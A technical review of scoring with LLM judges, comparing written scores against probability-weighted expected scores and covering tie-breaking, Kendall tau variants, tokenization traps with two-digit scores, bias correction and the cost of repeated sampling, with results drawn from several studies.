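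The likelihood ranking put the real hypothesis first for 33% of papers, averaged over the seven models, compared with 17% for GPT-5 and 6% for guessing. Rajwal and colleagues also tried averaging the raw logits of the hypothesis's tokens, without converting them into probabilities. The average was again 33%, but results varied widely between models. Llama 3.2 1B rose from 32% to 53%, while Gemma 2 2B fell from 35% to 14%. Rajwal and colleagues suggest this is because Gemma 2 compresses its final logits. The 53% is the best of 14 combinations of model and method, picked after the results were known, so that combination would probably do worse on new papers.

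They also report that GPT-5 placed the real hypothesis above an incorrect one in only 37% of pairs, below the 50% expected from guessing. The figure is this low because they ranked the real hypothesis last of all sixteen whenever GPT-5 left it out of its top five. Treating the eleven unlisted hypotheses as tied would raise the figure to about 57%.

This is weak evidence for replacing judgments with likelihoods. The correct answer was the hypothesis the scientists had published rather than the one human raters preferred, and Rajwal and colleagues acknowledge that the published hypotheses may be more fluent than the alternatives. Memorisation is a less likely explanation for the Llama results, because those models' training data ends in December 2023, before the papers appeared. The study also changed the model, the prompt and the scoring method at the same time. Prompting the same seven models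 to judge each hypothesis would have separated the effect of the scoring method from the other changes.

### Traps in the implementation

To use the formulas, one has to know where the score appears in the reply and which tokens count as scores. When the prompt sets no fixed format, Wang and colleagues look for the last position at which score tokens have a combined probability above 50%. If they find none, they assign the minimum score of 1, so a formatting failure gets the same score as a terrible text. When an open-weight judge gives no reasoning, they start the reply themselves with words such as "Rating A:", so that the next token is the score.

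The same verdict often exists as several tokens. "Yes", "yes" and "yes" with a space in front are separate entries in the vocabulary, so their probabilities have to be added. Loose matching also picks up unrelated words. Gulati and Wunder found 765 tokens in Gemma 3's vocabulary that begin with "no", including "not" and "November". In their tests, using loose instead of exact matching changed the chance of ranking a correct solution above an incorrect one by at most about 0.1 percentage points, because the judge gave almost no probability to the unrelated tokens.

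Two-digit scores can cause much larger errors. Some models store 10 as one token, and others split it into "1" and "0". If a model splits it, the probability of "1" on a scale from 1 to 10 includes both scores of 1 and scores of 10. For example, if "1" has a probability of 0.30 and "0" follows it 90% of the time, then 10 has a probability of 0.27 and 1 has a probability of 0.03. Code that assigns the whole 0.30 to a score of 1 makes the expected score 2.43 points too low. The interface gives the probability of that "0" only if the judge wrote the "1", so recovering it may take a second request. A scale from 1 to 9, which Wang and colleagues use for most of their experiments, avoids the problem.

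Some of the probability always goes to tokens that are not scores, such as the first word of an explanation. *TrustJudge* criticises G-Eval's formula for this reason, because the score probabilities it uses may not add up to 1. Suppose the judge of text A puts 20% of its probability on other words and divides the rest among 3, 4 and 5 in the same proportions as before. The plain sum falls from 4.30 to 3.44, below text B's 3.70, although nothing about A's quality has changed. The remedy is to renormalise, which means dividing by the total probability of the score tokens:

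$$E = \frac{\sum_i s_i \, p(s_i)}{\sum_i p(s_i)}$$

If that total is very small, the judge was probably about to write something other than a score, and the result deserves little trust.

Applying the softmax to the logits of the score tokens alone gives the same result, but applying it to their probabilities does not. TrustJudge's printed formula uses probabilities, although the accompanying text refers to logits. Applied as printed, the formula would change the expected scores of texts A and B to 3.26 and 3.15, because it gives a score with zero probability more than half the weight of the most probable score. Developers who copy the formula can correct this by using log-probabilities in the exponent.

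If a 20-token cap excludes a score, code usually treats that score's probability as zero. The resulting error is limited because a missing token cannot be more probable than the least probable token returned. If that token has a probability of 0.0001, leaving out one score on a 5-point scale shifts the expected score by at most 0.0004. On a 100-point scale, the errors from many missing scores can add up. For a yes-or-no judge, Gulati and Wunder assign 0.5 when neither verdict appears.

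Temperature changes the expected score too. At a temperature of 0.2, text A's expected score drops from 4.30 to 4.06 and text B's rises from 3.70 to 3.94. When the temperature is close to zero, both become 4 and the expected score is no better than the written score. Some software applies the temperature before it reports the probabilities and some does not, so it is safest to read them at a temperature of 1, as Wang and colleagues do.

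Even correct code can produce tied scores when a judge's probabilities are very close to 0 or 1. Gulati and Wunder report that, for one set of 1,319 mathematics solutions, Gemma 3's probability of "yes" was within 0.02 of 0 or 1 in 1,270 cases. Because of limited numerical precision, there were only 144 different values among all the solutions.

### Preferences for particular numbers

A judge may also favour some numbers regardless of the text. When Wang and colleagues asked GPT-4o to give a short explanation and then a score from 1 to 99 on MT-Bench, each multiple of 5 received an average probability of 3.6%, compared with 0.2% for each number next to a multiple of 5. A finer scale therefore adds less detail than its number of steps suggests.

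Asato, Shirai and Kertkeidkachorn (2026) try to measure and remove such preferences in *Mitigating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge via Random Number Generation*. They ask the judge for a random number from the scoring scale, using ten differently worded prompts, and average the probabilities. An unbiased model would give every number the same probability. Llama 3.1 8B instead favoured the highest score, Gemma 2 9B favoured both ends of the scale, and Qwen2.5 14B often favoured 1. The correction for a score $y$ is

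$$B(y) = \log U(y) - \log P_{\text{random}}(y)$$

where $U(y)$ is the equal share and $P_{\text{random}}(y)$ is the measured probability. During scoring, they add $\lambda B(y)$ to the logit of $y$ and then calculate the expected score. If the judge picks 5 as its random number 40% of the time on a 5-point scale, where the equal share is 20%, a full correction with $\lambda = 1$ halves the weight of 5 before renormalising. They choose the strength $\lambda$ on texts with human scores, so the method needs some labels.

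Asato and colleagues tested five open-weight judges with 7 to 14 billion parameters. The better version of the method puts the scoring instructions before the request for a random number. For the coherence of summaries, it raised the average Spearman correlation with human ratings from 0.34 to 0.38. For the similarity of two sentences, the average rose from 0.62 to 0.72, but most of that gain came from Llama, which rose from 0.07 to 0.47. The other four gained 0.06 or less. An older correction, which measures the bias by giving the judge an empty input such as "N/A", did better on average in two of the four tasks.

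The method barely improved correlation with human ratings of how helpful chatbot answers are, raising the average from 0.13 to 0.14. Most judges gave a 3 to the majority of answers, while people most often gave the top score of 4. But the judges did not favour 3 when they picked random numbers, so the correction made a 3 even more likely. The numbers a model favours when picking at random therefore don't reliably predict which scores it favours when rating texts.

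## Does the expected score agree with people better than the score the same judge writes?

When a judge chooses between two texts, its expected score usually matches people's choices more often than its written score does. Most of the gain comes from pairs where the judge writes the same score for both texts. The expected score helps little in predicting people's ratings of single texts, and with some judges it has done much worse than the written score. A clean test compares the two scores using the same judge and prompt, but some published comparisons also change the prompt.

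### The first results, on SummEval

Liu and colleagues tested the expected score when they introduced it in 2023. They had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 score SummEval's news summaries for coherence, consistency, fluency and relevance, and compared the results with human ratings. The table shows averages across the four qualities.

| Judge | Correlation with people | Written score | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
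| GPT-3.5 | Spearman | 0.346 | 0.401 |
| GPT-3.5 | Kendall | 0.317 | 0.320 |
| GPT-4 | Spearman | 0.502 | 0.514 |
| GPT-4 | Kendall | 0.446 | 0.418 |

The expected score raised the Spearman correlation with human ratings for both judges on all four qualities. The true gains may be slightly larger than those in the table, because the four Spearman figures for the expected score average 0.409 for GPT-3.5 and 0.523 for GPT-4, a little above the averages that Liu and colleagues print.

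The GPT-4 comparison is harder to interpret than the GPT-3.5 one because GPT-4's expected score is an average of 20 sampled answers. Averaging reduces both ties and random variation between samples. Liu and colleagues do not explain how they obtained GPT-4's written score. If it came from a single sample, part of the small gain comes from the reduced variation.

Measured by Kendall correlation, GPT-4's expected score agreed with people less than its written score did on all four qualities. Liu and colleagues attribute this to ties, and they warn that the written score's Kendall correlation overstates how well it evaluates summaries.

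### How ties can raise a correlation

Kendall's correlation has two common versions, tau-a and tau-b. Among $n_0$ pairs of texts, let $C$ be the number that the judge and people order the same way, and $D$ the number they order oppositely. Let $n_1$ be the number of pairs that the judge ties and $n_2$ the number that people tie. Then

$$\tau_a = \frac{C - D}{n_0} \qquad \tau_b = \frac{C - D}{\sqrt{(n_0 - n_1)(n_0 - n_2)}}$$

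Tau-a counts a tied pair in the denominator but not in the numerator. Tau-b's denominator shrinks as ties increase, so a tie lowers the judge's correlation less. Statistical software usually computes tau-b, which would explain the fall in GPT-4's figure.

Suppose people rank 16 summaries without ties, which makes 120 pairs. The judge's written scores tie 40 of the pairs and order 64 of the other 80 correctly. The expected score orders those 80 the same way and also orders the 40 tied pairs, 24 of them correctly.

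| | Written score | Expected score |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs right / wrong / tied | 64 / 16 / 40 | 88 / 32 / 0 |
| Accuracy, with half a point per tie | 70% | 73% |
| Tau-a | 0.40 | 0.47 |
| Tau-b | 0.49 | 0.47 |

The expected score ranks more than half of the 40 tied pairs correctly, so accuracy and tau-a both rise. Tau-b still falls, and would rise only if the expected score ranked at least 26 of them correctly.

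The choice of version can reverse a conclusion on real data too. Gondara, Novikova and colleagues (2026), in *The Format is the Filter*, had three recent judges score 15,406 chatbot answers in several formats, always using the written verdict. With DeepSeek-V4-Flash as the judge, the formats compared as follows:

| Format | Tau-b | Tau-a | Prompts where the top-scored answer was really the best |
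|---|---|---|---|
| Accept or reject | 0.55 | 0.22 | 50.5% |
| Score from 1 to 5 | 0.53 | 0.34 | 58.2% |
| Score from 0 to 100 | 0.52 | 0.38 | 60.7% |

The coarsest format has the highest tau-b, although it is the worst of the three for picking an answer. Gondara and colleagues used GPT-4's scores as the standard, so these figures do not measure agreement with people, but the way ties affect the two formulas does not depend on the standard.

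Ties can also raise Spearman. If people rank three texts first, second and third and the judge ties the top two, Spearman is 0.87. Breaking the tie with a coin toss gives 1 or 0.5 with equal chance, an average of 0.75. The Spearman gains in G-Eval therefore came despite a small advantage that ties gave the written score. Pairwise accuracy with half a point for a tie avoids this problem, because a tie scores the same as a random guess does on average.

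### Choosing between two answers

If a judge's probabilities matched the spread of human scores for a text, the expected score would have the lowest average squared error, and the most probable score would have the best chance of an exact match. Real judges' probabilities may not match people's scores, so the expected score's advantage has to be tested. Three studies from 2024, by Zawistowski, Hashemi and colleagues, and Lukasik and colleagues, tested it before the most thorough comparison appeared. According to Wang and colleagues, they showed that the expected score beat the written score for summaries, dialogue and other tasks that involve predicting a number.

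Wang and colleagues then compared the two scores for four judges: GPT-4o, Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Prometheus-2-7B, an open-weight model fine-tuned to evaluate texts. The written score was the judge's most probable score on a scale from 1 to 9, and the expected score was the mean of the same probability distribution. The table shows the accuracy of pointwise scoring when the judges scored without reasoning first.

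| Judge | MT-Bench, written | MT-Bench, expected | RewardBench, written | RewardBench, expected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 80.5% | 83.2% | 84.0% | 88.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 71.9% | 81.5% | 72.2% | 79.3% |
| Mistral-7B | 66.2% | 74.0% | 62.7% | 72.1% |
| Prometheus-2-7B | 73.5% | 81.6% | 66.0% | 75.2% |

The MT-Bench columns are better evidence of agreement with people because their labels are human votes. There, using the expected score instead of the written score raised agreement by 8 to 10 percentage points for the three small judges and by 2.7 points for GPT-4o. The small judges' written scores were significantly worse at the 5% level. GPT-4o's written score was significantly worse than its best pointwise result, 83.6%, which came from taking the expected score after a chain-of-thought.

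The largest gains came on the reasoning part of RewardBench, which pairs correct mathematics and code with incorrect versions. Llama's accuracy there rose from 64.8% to 81.9%. This is evidence that token probabilities help a judge detect errors, which is different from sharing people's preferences.

Across the study, the expected score was more accurate in 92 of 120 cases. The cases combine four judges, three ways of asking for a judgment, prompts with and without reasoning, and five sets of answers (MT-Bench and the four parts of RewardBench). Because the same answers appear in many cases, this count is much weaker evidence than 120 separate experiments. It also gives equal weight to a difference of 0.1 percentage points and one of 17.

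### How much of the gain comes from breaking ties?

Nearly all of it, in the cases that Wang and colleagues analysed. Let $t$ be the share of pairs that the written score ties, $a$ the expected score's accuracy on those pairs, and $d$ its advantage on the remaining pairs. Since a tie earns half a point, the total gain in accuracy is

$$\Delta = t\,(a - 0.5) + (1 - t)\,d$$

For pointwise scoring on MT-Bench without reasoning, their figures give:

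| | GPT-4o | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs that the written score ties | 21% | 45% |
| Accuracy of the expected score on those pairs | 62% | 71% |
| Gain from tied pairs, in percentage points | 2.5 | 9.5 |
| Gain from all other pairs | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Observed gain | 2.7 | 9.6 |

The parts for Llama add up to slightly more than the observed gain because the inputs are rounded. When the written score ranks two answers, the expected score almost always ranks them the same way or does equally well. Its advantage is that it also ranks pairs that the written score ties.

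GPT-4o's written scores tied about 240 of the 1,132 pairs. Its expected score ranked 62% of those correctly, or roughly 150 right and 90 wrong. That is clearly better than chance, since the standard error is about 3 percentage points, but far below GPT-4o's accuracy on the pairs that its written score separated. The human votes on the tied pairs were unanimous, so the ties reflect the coarseness of the judge's scores more than any real equality between the answers.

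Wang and colleagues also rounded the expected score to the nearest whole number, which still uses the probabilities but loses the fine distinctions. If the expected score did better only because it summarized the judge's opinion better than the most probable score, rounding should keep much of the gain. The table compares the rounded score on MT-Bench with the other ways of reading the distribution defined in the previous section.

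| Rule | GPT-4o | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| *Whole-number scores* | | |
| Written score | 80.5% | 71.9% |
| Median | 80.2% | 73.9% |
| Rounded expected score | 80.2% | 75.0% |
| First percentile | 81.0% | 79.2% |
| *Rules that can separate close texts* | | |
| Expected score | 83.2% | 81.5% |
| Risk-averse mean | 83.4% | 81.4% |
| Probability of superiority | 83.3% | 81.4% |
| Quantile comparison | 83.2% | 81.1% |

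Rounding the expected score removed all of the gain for GPT-4o and about two thirds of it for Llama. Some of Llama's remaining gain also came from breaking ties, because the rounded score tied 36% of pairs, compared with 45% for the written score. The first percentile did best among the whole-number rules for Llama and also tied the fewest pairs, at 23%.

The four rules at the bottom of the table are within half a percentage point of one another for each judge. A developer who already has the probabilities therefore gains little by replacing the expected score with a more elaborate rule. The risk-averse mean did slightly better than the expected score on RewardBench (79.9% against 79.3% for Llama), but the difference is too small to justify choosing it on accuracy alone.

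A finer scale did not make the written score as accurate as the expected score. When Wang and colleagues widened the scale from 1–9 to 1–99, GPT-4o's written scores still tied on 22% of the MT-Bench pairs, and their accuracy fell from 80.5% to 78.4%. Llama's ties dropped to 26% and its accuracy rose to 75.1%, still well below the accuracy of its expected score. The expected score rounded to a whole number improved much more. For GPT-4o, its ties fell to 4% and its accuracy reached 82.7%, almost the same as without rounding. A whole number from 1 to 99 can be precise enough, but the judge's most probable number usually isn't, partly because it tends to be a multiple of 5.

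The expected score also reduced squared error on MT-Bench, from 0.145 to 0.097 for GPT-4o and from 0.142 to 0.104 for Llama. This test included the pairs on which people disagreed. A comparison of written scores can only produce a win, a loss or a tie, so it cannot give the right prediction, 0.67, when two thirds of voters prefer one answer.

### Predicting ratings of single answers

Girrbach and colleagues tested a wider set of judges and also compared their scores with ratings of single answers. Their baseline was a written score from 1 to 10, and they broke ties at random, so a tied pair earned half a point on average. The table shows mean accuracy over ten sets of paired answers and mean Pearson correlation over seven sets of ratings.

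| Judge | Pairs, written | Pairs, expected | Ratings, written | Ratings, expected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4 | 0.74 | 0.80 | 0.59 | 0.59 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.76 | 0.80 | 0.61 | 0.60 |
| Selene-1 70B | 0.78 | 0.82 | 0.63 | 0.64 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 0.76 | 0.71 | 0.62 | 0.52 |
| Qwen3 14B | 0.74 | 0.64 | 0.53 | 0.29 |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.75 | 0.57 | 0.55 | 0.16 |
| Prometheus-2 7B | 0.66 | 0.00 | 0.36 | none |

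Using the expected score raised the first three judges' agreement with people on pairs by 4 to 6 percentage points, but barely changed their correlation with single ratings. The Qwen models got worse on both measures, and Prometheus produced no usable results.

The average also overstates the gain in agreement with people. On the MT-Bench human votes, the first three judges' accuracy rose by only 2 or 3 percentage points, from 65% to 67% or 68%. It rose by 10 to 13 points on RewardBench 2, which does not consist of votes between two acceptable answers. Accuracy on MT-Bench is far lower here than in Wang and colleagues' study because Girrbach and colleagues did not limit the test to unanimous votes.

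Only two of the seven sets of ratings come from people. For the three judges whose expected scores worked on pairs, the correlations with those human ratings were:

| Judge | FLASK, written | FLASK, expected | BiGGen Bench, written | BiGGen Bench, expected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4 | 0.54 | 0.50 | 0.44 | 0.47 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.51 | 0.46 | 0.44 | 0.43 |
| Selene-1 70B | 0.51 | 0.54 | 0.47 | 0.45 |

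The expected score agreed with people better in two of the six comparisons and worse in four, and agreement fell by 0.01 on average. Of the results on human ratings, this is the closest to showing no effect.

However, the comparison does not isolate the effect of the expected score, because the two prompts differ. The prompt for the written score includes a rubric that describes each level and has the judge write detailed feedback before its score. The prompt for the expected score has no such rubric and asks only for a whole number from 0 to 10. The missing rubric and feedback could lower agreement with people while the probabilities raise it, and the comparison cannot separate the two effects. The gains on pairs have the same problem.

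Even in a clean test, a large gain in correlation would be surprising. Suppose a judge has an underlying opinion with decimals, and its written score is that opinion rounded to a whole number. Rounding adds an error with a variance of about 1/12. If the underlying scores have standard deviation $\sigma$ and a correlation of $r$ with people's ratings, the rounded scores have a correlation of roughly

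$$r_{\text{rounded}} \approx r\,\sqrt{\frac{\sigma^2}{\sigma^2 + 1/12}}$$

If $r = 0.60$ and the judge's scores have a standard deviation of 2 points, as they might on a 10-point scale, rounding lowers the correlation only to 0.59. With a standard deviation of 1 point it falls to 0.58, and with 0.5 points to 0.52. The formula is an approximation and becomes less accurate as the spread narrows, but it may explain why G-Eval's GPT-3.5 gained 0.055 on summaries, where one digit often dominated the scores, while judges that rated a wide mixture of good and bad answers gained almost nothing. A correlation over such a mixture depends mostly on large differences in quality, which whole numbers already capture, whereas choosing between two good answers depends on small differences.

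Girrbach and colleagues' test of longer rankings fits this account. For each of 1,000 prompts, they had the judges score answers from 22 models and compared the resulting ranking with GPT-5-mini's. Llama's average Spearman correlation rose from 0.30 with written scores to 0.45 with expected scores, Selene's from 0.40 to 0.48 and Phi-4's from 0.38 to 0.42. The reference ranking also came from a model, and the prompts again differed, so the result is more about the value of fine distinctions than about agreement with people.

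### The probability of "yes"

Girrbach and colleagues also asked each judge whether an answer was good and used the probability of "yes" as the score. On pairs, this score did better than a written score for all three Qwen models, raising their results from 0.74–0.76 to 0.78–0.80, and slightly better for Phi-4. It did 1 point worse for Llama and 4 points worse for Selene. On the human votes in MT-Bench, the two methods' results were within about 1 point of each other for every judge except Qwen3 32B, which gained 3 points from using the probability, and Prometheus, which did not follow the prompt and fell from 60% to 8%.

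For single ratings, the probability of "yes" correlated less with human ratings than the written score did, for every judge. Phi-4's average correlation fell from 0.59 to 0.52 and Selene's from 0.63 to 0.52. The probabilities were mostly close to 0 or 1. If a mediocre answer gets 0.97 and an excellent one gets 0.999, the order is right, but the distance between them doesn't reflect the distance between people's ratings, and Pearson correlation depends on those distances. Converting each probability to its log-odds would spread the values out without changing their order and might recover some of the loss, but Girrbach and colleagues report only the untransformed probabilities.

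### Why the expected score failed for Qwen and Prometheus

Girrbach and colleagues attribute the Qwen results to miscalibrated logits: the probabilities of the score tokens do not reflect the model's assessment of the answer. Another possible cause is that Qwen's tokenizer splits the score 10 into two tokens, while Llama's keeps it as one.

Suppose a judge puts 70% on 10 and 30% on 8 for an excellent answer, which gives an expected score of 9.4. If the code reads only the first token and counts the "1" in "10" as a score of 1, it computes 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 8 = 3.1. A decent answer to which the judge gives a 7 with certainty would then rank above the excellent one. This error reverses more of the ranking when the judge considers more answers perfect.

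Several results fit this explanation. Two of the Qwen judges had negative correlations with the human ratings in BiGGen Bench, −0.06 for Qwen3 14B and −0.11 for Qwen3 32B. An inverted scale can make the correlation negative, whereas uninformative probabilities would leave it near zero. *Judging What We Cannot Solve* (2026), a study of judges for research-level mathematics, found that two other Qwen3 models gave scores heavily concentrated near 10 on a 1-to-10 scale, where the error would do the most damage. The same Qwen judges did well when Girrbach and colleagues read the probability of "yes", so their probabilities are informative for at least one question. On LFQA, a set of long answers to questions, the expected score improved all three Qwen judges by 2 or 3 points.

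This doesn't prove that the code made the error. A judge's probabilities may instead be informative for a yes-or-no question but not for a number. Running the Qwen judges again on a scale from 0 to 9, where every score is a single digit, would be an easy way to find out which explanation is right. Until someone does, the Qwen results are only weak evidence against expected scores in general, but they give developers good reason to check whether a model writes 10 as one token or two.

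Prometheus failed for a simpler reason. Its developers trained it to write feedback before a score, and it did not follow the instruction to output only a number. Its accuracy of 0.00 is far below the 50% that guessing would give, so the method was evidently not producing scores at all. When Wang and colleagues started the same model's reply for it, its expected score did much better than its written score. The model's token probabilities therefore contained useful information that Girrbach and colleagues' prompt did not extract.

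### Evidence from 2026

*JudgeMoE* (Liu, James and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct replication. It tested six open-weight judges with 7 to 12 billion parameters, including two Qwen models, on human ratings of summaries, dialogue, explanations, chatbot answers and translations. The written score was the most probable label, and the expected score was the average of the same labels weighted by their renormalised probabilities, so the two scores differed only in how they summarised the same distribution. The expected score had the higher Spearman correlation with human ratings in most of the runs that gave a usable result for both scores, across 30 judge-dataset combinations and five scoring ranges.

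Excluding some runs probably makes the expected score's advantage look smaller than it is. When a judge writes the same score for every text, the score contains no information about the ranking, but Liu, James and colleagues leave the run out because its rank correlation is undefined. They also found that each of the five ranges, from 1–3 to 1–100, was the best for at least one combination, so a range that maximises the gain for one judge may do poorly with another.

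*RUBRIC-ARROW* (2026) tests more directly whether probabilities break ties meaningfully. Its judge was trained to score answers against a rubric and tested on two instruction-following benchmarks. On InfoBench, adding the probabilities resolved 98 of 140 ties and preserved 305 of 312 decisions that were already correct. On IFBench, it resolved 68 of 115 ties and preserved 234 of 255 correct decisions. Random numbers in place of the probabilities resolved about as many ties but preserved only 160 of the correct decisions on InfoBench and 130 on IFBench.

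The random version preserved about half of the correct decisions, as a coin toss for every pair would. Comparison with it therefore shows that the judge's probabilities contain information about the answers, but not that they break ties correctly. A better control would keep the judge's existing decisions and use random numbers only for the tied pairs, as Girrbach and colleagues did.

Ties remain common in written scores from newer closed models. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026), a study of using judges to pick the best of several answers, reports these tie rates on a sample of 500 prompts:

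| Judge | Tie rate |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 24.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 55.2% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 57.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 59.7% |

Letting a judge write decimals doesn't necessarily prevent ties. *Same Judgement, Different Scores* (2026) had GPT-5-mini score 2,284 answers on unusual scales. On a scale from 1.0 to 2.0, it gave 82.1% of them exactly 2.0, so about two thirds of randomly chosen pairs would tie at that score. On a scale from 0.74 to 15.74, it gave 42% of answers the maximum.

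These figures show how much a method that breaks ties could help, but neither study tested whether the models' probabilities would break them correctly. Some of the ties may also be correct. GPT-5-mini scored solutions to mathematics problems, among other answers, and two fully correct solutions can reasonably receive the same score.

There is some evidence that a finer score reduces error against human ratings even without token probabilities. In *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026) had ten reasoning models rate the sentiment and toxicity of sentences, and compared their written scores with the average of 10 to 15 human ratings. After conversion to a 7-point scale, the average error was 0.44 points for scales of 0–1 and 0–100, and 0.55 for scales of 1–7 and −3 to 3. Part of the difference arose because the judges tended to overrate toxicity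 on the −3 to 3 scale. But a finer score should still help, because the average of many people's ratings is rarely a whole number. Even a judge that always gave the whole number nearest the human average would have an average error of about 0.25 points on a 7-point scale. An expected score can also avoid this rounding error, although Vaugrante and Hagendorff did not test one.

### When the expected score helps

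The expected score helps most when a judge rates texts one at a time and someone then has to choose between texts of similar quality. The gain mostly disappears when the judge sees both texts in one prompt and scores each of them. Without reasoning, the MT-Bench accuracy that Wang and colleagues measured in this setting changed as follows:

| Judge | Written scores | Expected scores |
|---|---|---|
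| GPT-4o | 86.5% | 86.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 82.4% | 81.2% |
| Mistral-7B | 79.8% | 80.4% |
| Prometheus-2-7B | 80.8% | 80.9% |

A judge that sees both texts can compare them and score them differently, which leaves fewer ties for the probabilities to break. For the three small judges, the written score's agreement with people in this format also came close to or exceeded the best results from scoring texts separately. A developer without access to probabilities can therefore get much of the benefit by changing the prompt, though this requires more comparisons.

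Token probabilities also improve accuracy when a small judge names only the better of two texts and reverses its verdict when their order changes. In this setting, Llama's accuracy on MT-Bench rose from 63.0% to 76.5%, and Mistral's from 51.5% to 65.5%. Wang and colleagues also tested a version in which the judge reasoned first and could declare a tie. Llama scored 57.5% when they combined the verdicts from the two orders, and 78.1% when they averaged the probabilities across orders and then took the most probable verdict. Using the mean instead of the most probable verdict did not change accuracy, so the gain came from keeping the strength of each preference until the two orders were combined.

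Breaking ties helps only if the judge's probabilities favour the right answer. In the same kind of comparison, without reasoning, Prometheus fell from 43.0% to 33.4%, worse than guessing, because its probabilities favoured the wrong answer and using them turned ties into mistakes. Breaking ties also requires the judge to put some probability on more than one score, which it does less often after writing out its reasoning.

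A developer can use the formula for the gain to check these conditions in advance. If 25% of pairs tie and the expected score gets 62% of them right, accuracy rises by 3 percentage points. If it gets only 52% right, the gain is half a point. Measuring the tie rate requires no human labels, but measuring accuracy on ties does, and small samples give a poor estimate of it. Among 300 labelled pairs, 75 would be tied, and the standard error of the accuracy on them would be nearly 6 percentage points. A result of 62% would be only about two standard errors above guessing. It is more efficient to score a large unlabelled set first and collect human votes only on the pairs that the written score ties.

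## Can a text-only judge recover the same information?

A user with text-only access can recover much of what token probabilities would show, but this usually takes more work. The user can estimate the probabilities by sampling the judge many times, although separating two similar texts can take hundreds of samples. Asking the judge to state its probabilities takes fewer calls, but this worked badly with GPT-4o-mini, and the tests on newer models also changed other parts of the prompt, so they don't isolate its effect. Asking the judge to compare two texts directly resolves most ties. Correcting the scores with a few human labels mainly helps when they are too high or too low overall, and improves the ranking less.

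### Repeated sampling

Liu and colleagues approximated GPT-4's expected score by averaging 20 samples drawn at temperature 1. At this temperature, the average approaches the exact expected score as the number of samples grows.

A single sampled score is a poor substitute for the distribution. In the experiment by Girrbach and colleagues, a single sampled score matched the judge's most frequent score only 40 to 80% of the time. If the earlier texts A and B were each scored once, A would fail to score higher than B 46% of the time.

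Averaging reduces this noise at a known rate. If each score has standard deviation $\sigma$ and the draws are independent, the sum of $n$ scores has variance $n\sigma^2$. Dividing the sum by $n$ divides its variance by $n^2$, so the standard error of the average is

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{n\sigma^2}{n^2}} = \frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{n}}$$

Text A's scores have a variance of 0.31, or a standard deviation $\sigma$ of about 0.56. The average of 20 samples has a standard error of 0.12. When a user compares two such texts, both averages have sampling error, so the standard error of the gap is $\sigma\sqrt{2/n}$ for $n$ samples of each. To measure a gap of 0.1 with a standard error of 0.05, the user needs $2 \times 0.31 / 0.05^2$, or about 250 samples of each text.

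The table shows how often sampling would rank two texts in the same order as their exact expected scores when those scores differ by 0.1. The last column shows how much of the expected score's correlation with human ratings would remain, assuming expected scores have a standard deviation of 0.5 across texts.

| Samples per text | Standard error of the average | Same order, for a gap of 0.1 | Correlation kept |
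|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.25 | 61% | 90% |
| 20 | 0.12 | 71% | 97% |
| 100 | 0.06 | 90% | 99% |
| 250 | 0.04 | 98% | over 99% |

Twenty samples are therefore enough to compute a correlation over a varied set of texts, or to separate A from B, whose expected scores are 0.60 apart. They are not enough to choose reliably between texts that the judge rates almost equally. If a judge puts 95% on a 4 and 5% on a 5, all 20 samples will be 4s more than a third of the time, and their average won't reflect the chance of a 5.

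Scoring 1,000 texts with 250 samples each takes 250,000 judgments, compared with 1,000 for a judge that returns log-probabilities. If each prompt is 1,000 tokens long and each request returns one answer, the user pays for 250 million input tokens instead of 1 million. In *Bridging Human and LLM Judgments*, Maia Polo, Wang and colleagues (2025) sampled 50 judgments per item from three open-weight judges, but used log-probabilities for three GPT models because they considered sampling prohibitively expensive. A user can save money by sampling a few judgments of every text first, then sampling more only for texts whose average scores are close.

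Log-probabilities can vary between identical requests too, but much less than sampled scores do. *Implicit and Explicit Research Quality Score Probabilities from ChatGPT* (Thelwall and Yang, 2025) gives an example in which GPT-4o-mini scored the same article five times. It wrote a 3 every time, while the expected scores calculated from its token probabilities ranged from 3.08 to 3.18, with a standard deviation of about 0.05. Given those probabilities, single sampled scores would have a standard deviation of about 0.33. For this article, one expected score was roughly as precise as the average of 40 sampled scores.

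### Asking the judge for its probabilities

A user can also ask the judge to give a percentage for each score, then calculate the expected score from those percentages. This takes one request and no special access. Thelwall and Yang tested it on 96,800 journal articles that UK universities had submitted to the Research Excellence Framework 2021, a national assessment of research quality. GPT-4o-mini rated each article from one to four stars based on its title and abstract. They compared this method with a standard prompt from earlier work, which let the model discuss the article before scoring it, and ran each prompt five times.

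Experts had rated every article for the assessment, but the organisers destroyed the individual ratings and published only the share of each department's work at each level. Thelwall and Yang therefore used the department's average rating as a proxy for the quality of each of its articles. The table shows how each method's Spearman correlation with this proxy compared with the standard prompt's.

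| What the prompt requests | Score used | Correlation with the proxy |
|---|---|---|
| A discussion and a score | Written score | Baseline |
| A score only | Written score | Lower |
| A score only | Average weighted by token probability | Slightly higher |
| A percentage for each score | Score with the highest percentage | Much lower |
| A percentage for each score | Average weighted by stated percentage | Lower still |

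The token-weighted average had the highest correlation in 24 of 34 fields, which contained 98% of the articles. It did worst in the arts and humanities, where it came first in only three of ten fields. Using the stated percentages as weights was best in five fields. Using only the score with the highest stated percentage was best in one other field, the smallest.

The two score-only rows are the cleanest evidence for token probabilities, because they use the same prompt and differ only in how the score is calculated. The stated percentages came from a different prompt, and that prompt's wording could partly explain their poor result. Thelwall and Yang did not test other wordings because of the cost.

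All articles from one department in a field have the same proxy value, so the test cannot measure whether a method ranks them correctly against each other. A judge could also do well by recognising topics or writing styles that are common in highly rated departments. Even the best correlation was below 0.5, although a correlation with individual ratings might be higher.

The stated percentages did badly mainly because they hardly varied. More than half of GPT-4o-mini's replies gave the same table, which has an expected score of 2.9: 10% for one star, 20% for two, 40% for three and 30% for four. If half of all articles receive this table, at least a quarter of random pairs tie at 2.9, and the method was meant to prevent such ties.

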